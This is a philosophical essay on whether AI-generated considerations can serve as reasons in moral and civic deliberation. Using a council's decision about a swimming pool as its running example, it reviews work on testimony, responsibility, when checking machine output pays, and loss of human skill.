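*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) defends a version of the argument for artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to help people become morally better. It contrasts deference with "inspiration", in which a source prompts someone to work a thing out for herself. Suppose Sonja is thinking of going for a walk and Rahij notices rain. He can tell her that it is raining, or point to the window so that she sees it. Either way she gains a reason to stay in. If she later finds that Rahij is untrustworthy, she has grounds to doubt that it was raining only if she relied on his word.

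A source can inspire people without knowing anything about the subject. In an example from Landes and colleagues, two coworkers, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in their latest paper are wrong. One day the joke prompts Sonja to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. They add that she could have found it after mishearing gibberish from a text-to-speech program. They conclude that people can learn moral truths from an AI system whether or not it believes its outputs or has any expertise.

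However, the joke is weak support for a conclusion about LLMs because it contained no information about Sonja's draft. She both found and checked the mistake herself, and a calendar reminder might have worked just as well. By contrast, an LLM that mentions the school lessons gives the councillors something they hadn't thought of.

Landes and colleagues also prefer inspiration to deference because they accept Hills's point that people have to form moral understanding for themselves. They add an argument from the philosopher Fileva that a community can correct its moral mistakes only if its members use their own judgement, so someone who simply defers is free-riding on the thinking of others. If every councillor deferred to the same system, nobody would be left to notice its errors.

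They advise building "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines". An authority machine tells the user what to do, for example to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, and its designers want users to follow the advice exactly. Landes and colleagues put two existing proposals in this class. One is for systems that would take over moral decisions entirely. The other is for systems that apply values the user entered earlier, which give the user little occasion to question those values.

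Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers. It asks people why they hold a view, supplies relevant facts, and points out vague terms, biases and contradictions. It can also describe how others have acted in similar situations. Landes and colleagues also approve of iSAGE, a proposed LLM trained on a user's ethical views and past decisions, if it prompts people to reflect on whether their choices fit their values.

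It matters whether the user treats the system's output as something to examine, and phrasing advice as a question doesn't ensure this. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, while a blunt claim that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can lead someone to examine a motive she had never put into words. Landes and colleagues expect a conversational design to encourage such examination. Later experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett give some reason to doubt this, because people who used AdviceAI moved towards its recommendation even when it came without reasons. A Socratic system that recommends nothing might do better, but this would need testing.

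### A random generator, a book, a parrot and a property developer

A program that prints random strings of 20 letters and spaces could print "schools use the pool". A councillor who saw this and checked with the schools would have the same reason to keep the pool open as if a headteacher had written to her. But even at a million strings a second, the program would take on average about 100,000 times the age of the universe to print that string. A reason can therefore be valuable even when its source is not worth consulting.

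A book doesn't understand its contents, but its author presumably did, and a reader who trusts a theorem without following the proof is relying on that author. If the reader follows every step, they would still have grounds to believe the theorem even if the author turned out to have copied the proof without understanding it. An LLM is a less clear case than a book. People who understood their subjects wrote much of its training text, but it combines that material in new ways, so perhaps nobody has ever understood a particular claim it produces.

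Now suppose the council's solicitor owns a parrot. It has heard her say that a covenant, a binding condition attached to the land, forbids houses on the site, and it repeats the sentence. A councillor can look for the covenant in the deeds, and if she finds it, she no longer needs to rely on the parrot. If she can't check, the parrot's words are useful only as a record of what the solicitor said. The parrot would also keep repeating them after a court had lifted the covenant, whereas the solicitor would stop. A reason from a source that doesn't understand it may be just as good today, but someone else has to notice when it stops being true.

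A dishonest person can also make a good point. A developer who wants to build flats tells the council that the pool's roof contains asbestos, hoping to hasten its closure. If a survey confirms this, the asbestos matters as much as if the pool's manager had reported it, and the council would be wrong to dismiss it because of the developer's motives. But his motives do suggest that he may have left something out, such as a grant that would pay for the asbestos to be removed. He understands the reasons, so a source's understanding does not protect against such omissions.

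The developer's case shows a limit to the second premise. A councillor can judge whether the asbestos is real and relevant without considering who mentioned it. But to judge whether it justifies closure, she also has to consider what the case leaves out, and knowing who compiled it helps her guess what that is.

### Choosing what is relevant

One objection is that finding relevant considerations itself takes understanding. There are countless facts about the pool, such as the colour of the lockers, and picking out the school lessons as relevant seems to require some grasp of what is at stake. If a system has no such grasp, it is unclear why anyone should take its selection seriously.

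A point that has passed the councillors' own checks is worth no less, whether or not selecting well requires understanding. If it does, a system that selects well has the understanding it needs, and the worry disappears. If it does not, a system can select well without understanding.

A metal detector finds coins without understanding money, because coins are made of metal. It also finds nails and bottle caps, but digging them up takes a minute and they are easy to tell from coins. An LLM may likewise find relevant points without understanding them, through regularities in what people have written about closing public buildings.

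The objection does, however, support the prediction that a system that depends on such regularities will probably miss considerations peculiar to one town, such as the fire brigade drawing water from the pool, just as a metal detector will never find a banknote. The list would then be incomplete, but the points on it would be no worse.

### When people do not check

The argument applies only when people evaluate what they read, and they often don't. A councillor has neither the time nor the training to check everything. If she accepts that there is a covenant because the system listed it, she is relying on the system, so it matters what kind of source the system is.

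That is correct, but what she needs from the system in that case is reliability, and a thermometer can be reliable without understanding anything.

The source also matters to people who do evaluate reasons, because they have to decide which ones are worth their time. Landes and colleagues accept this and say that a source needs "legitimacy" for people to take its suggestions seriously. In another version of their example, Rahij jokingly asks Sonja, as he always does, whether she ran the right statistical tests, and she ignores him. When Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, then asks the same question, she has good reason to check.

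Suppose that one in ten of Sonja's drafts contains a mistake. Rahij makes his joke about every draft, so it leaves the probability of a mistake at 10 per cent. Billy asks his question of half the colleagues who have made a mistake and a tenth of those who haven't, so his question raises the probability to about 36 per cent. If checking takes an hour and finding a mistake now would save Sonja four hours later, she should check whenever the probability is above 25 per cent, which means checking after Billy's question but not after Rahij's joke. Once she has found a mistake, though, her grounds for correcting it are the same whoever prompted her to look.

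An inspiration machine therefore needs enough credibility for people to consider its outputs, but not so much that they stop examining them. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, partly because people expect an assistant to make choices easier.

### Words that nobody stands behind

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the blogger TsviBT, argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text as well as its words, so two identical texts can deserve different responses. A person who asserts something stakes some of her reputation on it, and others can keep track of how reliable she is on different subjects. They can ask what she meant, which possibilities she rejected and what she is still unsure of. She may also keep thinking about the question and correct herself later. TsviBT holds that nobody stands behind LLM text in these ways, and that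 people should not share it as if somebody had written it.

The essay also explains why communities need to trace claims to their origin. In its example, David thinks that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. But Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one source for the accusations. The council's consultation could go wrong in the same way. If 40 residents ask the same LLM to draft their objections, and it puts the same invented covenant in each, the councillors may think that 40 people independently know about the covenant.

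These are good reasons for residents to say when an LLM wrote their comments, and for the council not to count the covenant as 40 separate reports. But if a councillor finds a real covenant in the deeds, these reasons do not weaken the case against selling the site to a house builder. TsviBT also argues that anyone who shares surprising LLM text either has not investigated it, and so doesn't know that it is right, or has investigated it and could write something better. This is sound advice about publishing, but the councillors need to make a decision, and they can use a point they have investigated whether or not they could have put it better.

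The councillors still lose something when they can't question a source that understands its claim. An engineer who says that the roof will last eleven years can explain, if asked, that she inspected only the east side. An LLM will also answer that question, but its answer may not describe how it arrived at the figure, so the councillors have one more claim to check. This makes evaluating the reason slower and less certain, but a reason that passes the evaluation is just as good as before.

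Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's outputs, by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe or do anything. They start from Brandom's view that anyone who asserts something is responsible for justifying it. They argue that people cannot hold a machine responsible, because it makes no sense to suppose that a machine feels remorse or suffers punishment, and they conclude that machines cannot assert anything.

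Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. But the parrot has not described anything, and it does not know that something red cannot also be green. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like these squawks. People can use the outputs to justify their beliefs once somebody vouches for the machine. That person need not be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform well over time and that her peers respect her judgement.

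This is compatible with having people judge proposals generated by machines. A councillor who checks the nine miles on a map and repeats the claim at the meeting has vouched for it, on better grounds than the machine's track record. The claim that machine outputs alone give no reason for belief is also weaker than it sounds, because Sparrow and Flenady allow people to draw conclusions from a reliable correlation. People have good reason to leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, although the sound is not an assertion. Somebody may have vouched for the alarm when it was installed, but a person who found an unmarked alarm and noticed that it sounded before every fire could vouch for it herself.

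*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) argues that attempts to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. Nikolaj Møller summarises and criticises part of this case in *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), an essay for the organisation Media Evolution. In his summary, Sparrow holds that people should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. According to this argument, people recognise these qualities through body language, facial expressions and tone of voice, which AI applications lack.

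Møller offers a counterexample to each step. Readers often judge that an author is wise from the text alone, and people might take advice from a paralysed veteran who speaks through a computer. A trusted friend can also pass on advice from someone the listener has never met. The last counterexample is Henry, a shy man with a stutter who prefers not to advise anyone and has no moral authority in his community. His family have good reason to follow his advice because they know he has excellent judgement about Christian morality. Møller concludes that good judgement matters, not authority.

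Sparrow and Møller are discussing when to follow advice. A councillor who examines a consideration for herself doesn't need its source to have authority or good judgement. Where people do defer, Møller's own account makes deferring to machines harder to justify, because he looks for two signs of good moral judgement. One is freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias, which an AI system might achieve. The other is experience of facing similar situations, and an LLM has only other people's accounts of those.

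### Conversation without cooperation

The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation depends on cooperation. Speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs, to say only what they have grounds for, to stay relevant and to be clear. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present LLMs cannot cooperate in this sense. On this view, cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's aim in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly.

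Almotahari argues that LLMs lack this disposition by considering what people owe each other, rather than by looking inside an LLM. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect without returning it is taking advantage. If you walk off while somebody is answering your question, you owe that person an explanation or an apology, but you owe an LLM nothing if you close the tab while it is answering. If the LLM had discursive respect for you, you would owe it respect in return, so it doesn't have any. He concludes that LLMs cannot make assertions, because assertion in his sense is a way of passing on knowledge that depends on the ability to cooperate.

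Almotahari's inference that an LLM has no respect for its users because they owe it nothing is questionable. Users may owe it nothing because, as he suggests, rudeness cannot harm it, but it might still be reliably disposed to serve their aims in the conversation. He would answer that a disposition that creates no duty in return is not respect in the relevant sense, but then his conclusion is compatible with an LLM that tells people everything they wanted to know. He also allows that people may gain knowledge from LLMs as they do from a reliable clock. People need even less from a source that gives them considerations to check than from a clock, because they simply believe the time it shows.

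Cooperation matters more when listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose the council asks its solicitor what stands in the way of selling the site, and she mentions only the covenant. The councillors can reasonably infer that she knows of no other serious obstacle, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it. Grice called such unstated conclusions implicatures. If an LLM lists only the covenant, the councillors need separate evidence that its answers are usually complete before they draw the same conclusion.

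### What a listed item is worth

A simple model brings these effects together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The average value of one item on a list is

*prb* − (1 − *p*)*fc* − *k*

Here *p* is the share of items that are good, and *r* and *f* are the reader's acceptance rates for good and bad items. She gains *b* from accepting a good item, loses *c* from accepting a bad one, and loses *k* from checking any item.

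Suppose only 30 per cent of the items are good, but the reader accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Let *b* and *c* both be 10 and *k* be 1. The value of an item is then 2.7 − 0.7 − 1, or 1.0, so the list is worth reading even though most of it is bad. If she accepts 40 per cent of the bad items, the value falls to −1.1 and she would be better off without the list. She breaks even when she accepts about 24 per cent of the bad items.

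The model can also show when checking is worthwhile. The table compares the value per item of three policies, based on the careful reader who accepts 10 per cent of bad items. Accepting everything saves the effort of checking but lets in every bad item.

| Share of good items | Ignore the list | Check each item | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −1.0 | −8.0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
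| 80% | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Checking is the best policy when between 20 and 80 per cent of the items are good. Below that range, the list isn't worth reading. Above it, the time spent checking and the loss of good items wrongly rejected outweigh the benefit of catching bad ones. The range moves upwards when mistakes are more serious. If accepting a bad item counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, as it might if the council is about to demolish the building, checking is best between about 43 and 96 per cent.

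The formula has no term for understanding, so if two systems have the same values of *p*, *r*, *f* and *k*, their lists are worth the same, even if only one system understands what it lists. But understanding could affect all four values. A system that understands reasons better would probably list more good ones, and if it could explain them well, readers might tell good from bad more accurately and quickly.

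Fluent writing without understanding could have the opposite effect on *f*. A random generator's mistakes are mostly gibberish, which nobody would accept, while an LLM's bad points can be as well written as its good ones.

The model adds up items as if they were independent, so it counts a point twice if the list words it in two ways. It has no penalty for missing items, so a one-sided list of good points scores as high as a balanced one. It also leaves out reader fatigue. Ten items at 1.0 each are worth 10 in total, but if a list of 40 tires the reader so much that she accepts 40 per cent of the bad items, the whole list is worth −44. Finally, the model covers only the effects on one decision, and not whether residents have anyone to hold to account or whether the councillors become better or worse judges over time.

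### Practising on objections that may be wrong

The model assumes that a bad item is worth nothing at best. *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning* (Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano, 2025) describes a use of LLMs for which this assumption is false. Proleptic reasoning means anticipating objections to an argument, stating them fairly and answering them. A student can give an LLM her essay and ask for counterarguments. She has to revise her argument if a counterargument is decisive, but she also learns something by working out why a flawed one fails.

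Kudina and colleagues connect this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates says that true opinions tend to run away unless people tie them down by working out a reason. Someone who has already answered the main objections to a true belief is less likely to abandon it when challenged. Kudina and colleagues also hope the exercise will counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down immediately any fact that opposed his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

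The model needs one more term to cover this use, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*d*, where *d* is the value of working out why a bad item fails. If *d* is 3, the value of an item rises from 1.0 to 2.9 for the careful reader and from −1.1 to about 0.2 for the careless reader. Even a list with no good items would be worth 0.7 per item to the careful reader. Output can therefore be useful when it is wrong, but only if people notice the error and can learn from it, and they learn little from rejecting gibberish.

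In a test that took three attempts and some editing of the prompt, Kudina and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for objections to an essay about virtue and temptation. It produced the objection that repeatedly resisting temptation might use up willpower and so make later resistance harder. Large replication studies have cast doubt on that idea, so the objection may well be mistaken, but a student who looked into it could still learn a good deal.

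Kudina has also used LLMs in her classes at Delft and Yale, where students asked them for two arguments and three counterarguments, with academic references, about using AI to help allocate social benefits. The students checked and reworked the answers, which prepared them for their classmates' objections, and found many references that the LLMs had made up. Ballsun-Stanton compares an LLM to a drunk tutor, who is usually right but sounds equally sure when he is wrong.

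The evidence that this improves students' reasoning is anecdotal. Kudina and colleagues call their classroom examples inconclusive and want formal evaluations. They expect the method to work best for people who already know the subject, because beginners are less likely to spot a bad objection. The method also depends on students' effort. In a colleague's critical-thinking class, many low-effort essays had the same structure and the same flaws, because ChatGPT had given the students almost identical answers.

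Appleton's *Large Language Models as Epistemic Rubber Ducks* similarly proposes using LLMs for reflection instead of for facts. The title refers to programmers' habit of explaining faulty code line by line to a rubber duck, which often helps them find the fault even though the duck understands and contributes nothing. An LLM can do more than the duck because it replies, but its replies can also mislead.

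Kudina and colleagues think that LLMs are especially suited to producing common objections, because they reproduce patterns that are frequent in their training text. This is useful to councillors preparing for a public meeting, who need to know what people are likely to say, though it would be a weakness in a search for a consideration that everyone else has missed. If the system falsely claims that the council has a legal duty to provide a pool, some residents may believe the same thing, and councillors who have already asked the solicitor will have an answer ready.

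## Responsibility and skill when people judge what machines propose

Residents who lose their pool will want to know who is responsible. The councillors voted, so they can't pass the blame to the system that listed the considerations. It is less clear what acting responsibly required them to do before the vote, and whether they will keep doing it once the system is nearly always right.

### A duty to evaluate reasons

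Babushkina (2025), in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, separates responsibility for a decision from responsibility in making it. Someone is responsible for a decision if others can fairly hold her to account afterwards. To be responsible in making it, she has to control her deliberation to avoid causing harm. A person can be willing to take the blame for a bad outcome without having done anything to prevent it.

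In Babushkina's example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you cannot see. An AI system estimates from a photograph how likely the animal is to be a dog. Its makers advertise a high success rate, but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it relies on snow to tell wolves from dogs. You don't know this. Your rule might be to adopt the animal only if it is a dog, but you can act only on what you have good reason to believe, and your only evidence is the system's output. You therefore have a duty to work out whether that output gives you good reason to believe the animal is a dog. If it doesn't, you don't have enough information to decide.

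Babushkina bases this duty on the vulnerability of those who depend on the decision. She also thinks rationality requires it, because people who don't evaluate their reasons rely on faith, emotion or luck.

She goes further and says that people should never use AI in decisions without another way of establishing the truth. She doubts that an opaque system's output is a good reason for belief, and compares it with asking a stranger or flipping a coin. This is unfair to a well-tested system. Unlike a coin, a classifier might have a record of telling dogs from wolves in thousands of varied photographs, and that record should count as additional support. The duty itself doesn't depend on her doubts. To fulfil it, you would ask which photographs the makers had used for testing, and the answer might reveal the problem with the snow.

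### Rivelli's conditions for legitimate assistance

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, asks when AI assistance in ethical deliberation is legitimate. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. In his view, LLMs may help only with discovery. He sets five conditions:

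- Identifiable people supply the decisive values and endorse the final justification.
- AI helps only with discovery, such as generating options and drafts, and its output carries no weight in justifying them.
- Each proposal takes the form of an explicit, step-by-step rule that people can assess.
- People alone accept, amend or reject the proposal, and they record their reasons and any dissent.
- They monitor the results, and revise or revoke the rule if it doesn't work as expected.

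Rivelli turns these conditions into a four-stage procedure. First, text-analysis software maps the existing literature on a problem, and people use the results to write a brief. A small group of experts then chooses a guiding principle and works with an LLM to draft several competing rules. For the council, one such rule might be to close the pool if repairs would cost more than £2 million. Next, a committee of different people debates the rules without the LLM, chooses one and writes its own argument for it. The committee can also reject them all and send the problem back, even to the first stage. Finally, data on the chosen rule's effects feed into the next round.

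Like Sparrow and Flenady, Rivelli holds that only someone who can take responsibility for a claim can assert it. He concludes that an LLM's text becomes a reason only when somebody adopts it. But if schools use the pool, that counts against closing it even before a councillor adopts the argument. Adoption adds a person who will answer for the argument. Requiring it is still useful, because the committee then can't give "the model ranked this the fairest" as its reason.

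Rivelli considers the objection that the committee will approve whatever it receives. He replies that competing proposals force people to compare them, that explicit rules are easier to find fault with than fluent prose, and that writing an argument makes people think. The house-price experiment gives some support to the first point, since people judged better when they saw evidence for every price. But Rivelli reports no test of his procedure, and a busy member could quietly ask an LLM to write the committee's argument.

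### Keeping evaluative authority with people

In their August 2026 proposal, *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues argue that people should keep the final authority to evaluate claims however capable AI becomes. They accept that a sufficiently reliable system could replace human evaluation if learning and correct output were all that mattered. But they hold that somebody must be answerable for whether a claim is warranted, and that an AI system cannot be.

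This argument shows that a person must answer for the claim, but not that she must evaluate it herself. The head of a hospital laboratory can responsibly answer for thousands of test results she never sees, because she checks the equipment and the staff. Accountability therefore requires somebody to evaluate the arrangement as a whole. To show that people should evaluate individual claims, Kuhn and colleagues need their other argument, that people who stop evaluating lose the ability.

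They recommend five activities to prevent this. People should form a view before consulting the system, question it, check its answers, connect them to what they already know, and then produce something of their own, such as an explanation in their own words.

### A councillor who checked every item

Suppose the system drafts the council's options as repairing, closing or leasing the pool. One councillor checks every point on the list, adds the missing cost of closing, asks the solicitor about the legal duty and votes for the lease. She never asks whether the real question is how people in the town get to swim, so nobody considers a subsidised bus.

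She is clearly responsible for her vote. Whether she reached it responsibly depends on how broadly we read the duty Babushkina describes. On a narrow reading, it covers only the outputs that someone uses as reasons, and she evaluated all of those. But Babushkina also says that a decision-maker should consider what might prevent her from making the right choice, which could include a poor list of options. Babushkina's own example has a similar gap because it allows only for a dog or a wolf. Someone who carefully tested the system on both could still bring home a coyote.

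Rivelli's procedure would let the councillor send the problem back to the framing stage, but it gives her little reason to do so. His committee reviews proposals much as programmers review code, without open-ended debate, and asks for new ones only if it accepts none. It would therefore accept a reasonably good lease.

Kuhn and colleagues' advice to think first would help more, provided she thought about the town's needs and not only about the building. She might think only about the building if a council officer had already called the agenda item "The future of the pool building". People, like machines, pass on narrow framings. Even evaluative AI, which lets people choose the options they examine, won't help if they have to choose from a fixed list.

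None of these proposals clearly requires her to question the framing, though they probably should. The experiment by Choi and colleagues suggested that a missing option can easily change a decision. A duty to question every framing would never end, because each new question has a framing too. But the council could reasonably be expected to ask once what problem it is trying to solve and what it would do if none of the listed options were available. That might take ten minutes. If the councillors had asked and still not thought of the bus, they would be much harder to blame.

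### When checking stops paying

Suppose checking an item costs 1 and an undetected error costs 50. If a proportion *q* of the items are bad, leaving all items unchecked costs an average of 50*q* each. A check that always catches errors is therefore worthwhile only when *q* is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the checker catches only a proportion *s* of the errors, the threshold rises to 1/(50*s*). The table shows the average cost per item.

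| Share of bad items | No check | Check that catches every error | Check that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

As the system improves, checking starts to look wasteful, and people get less practice at spotting errors. If 1 per cent of items are bad and each decision involves five items, a councillor who checks them all will come across a bad one about once in 20 decisions. Her skill may fade, which makes checking even less worthwhile. At an error rate of 3 per cent, a skilled checker saves the council money, but one who catches only half the errors costs it more than not checking. Councillors who had lost their skill would be right to stop checking, although they would have been better off keeping it.

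*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes this tendency as a trade-off between performance and reasoning. The better a model performs, the less incentive people have to reason through a task themselves.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) suggests that this happens in practice. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. Experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think independently, did better than others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. Thinking independently is therefore not always an advantage,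 particularly when the system is almost always right.

Other people pay too little attention to good advice. Buijsman also describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answers of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. They were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the system. Thinking before seeing the system's answer, as Kuhn and colleagues recommend, can evidently make people stick to their mistakes.

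The council can sensibly skip checks when errors are cheap and easy to correct, and when the system has a good record on similar items. If it gets a neighbouring pool's opening hours wrong, somebody will soon notice. Three considerations count against skipping:

- **Grave errors.** If a mistake leads the council to demolish the pool and costs 5,000, checking pays whenever more than 0.02 per cent of items are bad. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower, the council would need a random sample of about 15,000 similar items without a single error.
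- **Uneven errors.** A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time overall may be wrong 10 per cent of the time about the law, so the council should still check legal claims.
- **Practice.** If each check also maintains skill worth 0.5, the threshold in the original example falls from 2 per cent to 1.

Checking one item in ten at random is a useful compromise. It takes only a tenth of the effort of checking every item, keeps people in practice and can reveal that the system has got worse. But it misses most errors, so it doesn't suit decisions where one error would be disastrous.

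### Giving people more to do than check

Buijsman argues that organisations should avoid leaving people with nothing to do but check a system's answers. In one of the alternatives he describes, an insurance company's system automatically pays the claims that score highly, and the company regularly audits those payments. Employees judge the remaining claims without AI. They approve many of them, and anyone whose claim they reject can ask a person for the reasons.

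In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system, rather than two radiologists, read each scan independently. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. This found more cancers and saved radiologists a good deal of time. Another system, for sepsis, suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI.

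These arrangements keep people practising because they still do part of the job from scratch, but they don't protect every skill. Buijsman notes that the sepsis system works only if doctors remain good at judging which tests a patient needs, a task the system helps them with. If the insurance company's new employees see only difficult claims, they may find it harder to learn what an ordinary one looks like.

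The council could borrow from the screening study by having an officer read a random sample of residents' comments before seeing the system's summary. The officer would get regular practice and could catch important points that the system had left out.

### Evidence on loss of skill

Experiments that take an AI system away after people have used it give the most direct evidence of lost skill. Kuhn and colleagues describe several. In randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), people performed better while they had AI assistance, but once it was removed they did worse than people who had never had it. They also skipped problems about twice as often, even though the researchers had told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Some of the decline may therefore reflect less willingness to try rather than less ability.

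How people used the assistance seemed to matter. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for solutions did worse on their own afterwards than in a test beforehand, while the 27 per cent who asked for hints and clarification improved. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the difference came from how people used the tool and not from who they were, because both groups had similar scores beforehand. That conclusion is too confident, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

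K. Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave people a machine-learning system that made predictions over repeated rounds, then withdrew it without warning. While they had the system, people became less likely to overrule its wrong predictions, and after losing it they did worse than a group that had never had it. But participants who happened to see the system make mistakes early on relied on it less, and their skills did not decline. The council might copy this effect by occasionally planting a known error in a practice list. This experiment didn't use an LLM, so the results may differ for systems that write persuasive explanations.

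Other evidence suggests that effort matters. Pi and colleagues (2026) found that learners gained substantially more when they looked for errors in their own work before getting AI feedback than when the AI found the errors for them. Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,445 writing sessions and found that students who accepted AI text without reworking it wrote worse over time, while active use could improve their writing. However, weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to accept the text unchanged.

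Two studies suggest that loss of skill isn't inevitable. In a large study by Ates (2026), AI designs that made students reflect, or that combined several kinds of support, prepared them better for a later test without AI than direct AI feedback did. The study compared different uses of AI, so it doesn't show that any of them is better than learning without it. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that AI support can help people regulate their own learning if it is designed for that purpose.

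The wider research is hard to interpret. A 2026 review of AI's effects on learning in science and mathematics found that studies varied in quality and used very different methods. Weidlich and colleagues (2025) complain that many studies reporting benefits tested students while they still had the AI, which measures the AI's help more than what the students had learned. Short experiments have the opposite weakness, because they can't show whether people would recover their skills with a little practice.

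Most of this research also measures how well people solve problems or write, whereas the councillors mainly need to judge other people's arguments. They might become somewhat worse at writing a case for the pool yet still see what is wrong with one. The closest evidence comes from Darvishi and colleagues (2024), who found that students who had AI help when giving feedback on each other's work became less able to evaluate work independently, and that the effect grew with repeated use. K. Bauer and colleagues' finding about wrong predictions also concerns judgement, though not judgement of reasons.

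Given this evidence, it is risky to assume that councillors will remain good judges without practice. The evidence also points to another drawback of preemption, the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace one's own reasons, because people who follow that rule stop weighing reasons. Under the total evidence view, they should at least continue to weigh them.

### What a group knows

A group can tolerate some loss of skill as long as the members others rely on keep theirs. Hila distinguishes between beliefs that come from a reliable source and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding the reasons for a belief. Commuters can reasonably cross a bridge without knowing any engineering, but only because engineers worked out why certain designs are safe and can revise the standards when materials or evidence change.

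Hila therefore gives each person two duties. In their own area of competence, people should understand and evaluate the reasons for what they claim. Elsewhere, they may rely on others but should consider whether those others are reliable. If engineers also began to rely on an LLM without understanding its answers, the group's beliefs could remain accurate for years while fewer and fewer people knew why they were true. The group might then fail to notice when conditions changed and the answers became wrong.

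Hila also fears that LLMs would get worse, because their training depends on well-reasoned human work. Hila acknowledges that the problem might partly correct itself, since stagnating knowledge would give people a new incentive to reason. But by then, few people might be left who could teach others how to reason.

Hila says that LLMs only transmit knowledge whose basis people have already established. This part of the argument is dated, because it is hard to reconcile with a model that proves new theorems. But such proofs make the worry about groups more pressing, because once a computer has verified a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem before any of them understands why it is true.

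Hila proposes protecting reflective knowledge through guidance for individuals, norms promoted by institutions such as libraries, and rules set by organisations, written into law or built into the models. These proposals don't specify who should know what, and Hila offers no evidence that they would work.

Even in a small group, it is risky to leave to chance whether someone understands each reason for a decision. Suppose a decision rests on five reasons, and each of 12 councillors has an independent one-in-ten chance of properly understanding any given reason. The chance that at least one councillor understands a particular reason is about 72 per cent, but the chance that this is true of all five reasons is only 19 per cent. If the council instead makes a named councillor responsible for each reason, five people can cover them all, provided each does the work needed to understand theirs.

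It is easier for an institution to require a signature than to make sure the signer understands the decision. Written reasons aren't enough, because an LLM can write them. Having the signer answer questions aloud, without using the system, is a better test. If a council is deciding whether to close a swimming pool, for example, the councillor responsible for the school lessons should be able to explain why they count against closure, and whether they still would if the schools moved to another pool nine miles away. She should also be able to say what evidence would change her mind.

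Such questioning takes time, so the council should reserve it for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse. The council only needs someone who knows how reliable the chlorine pump is and can tell when it fails. But if the decision is whether to close the pool, somebody should understand each of the main reasons, and if a person who understands one of them leaves before the vote, somebody else will have to learn it.
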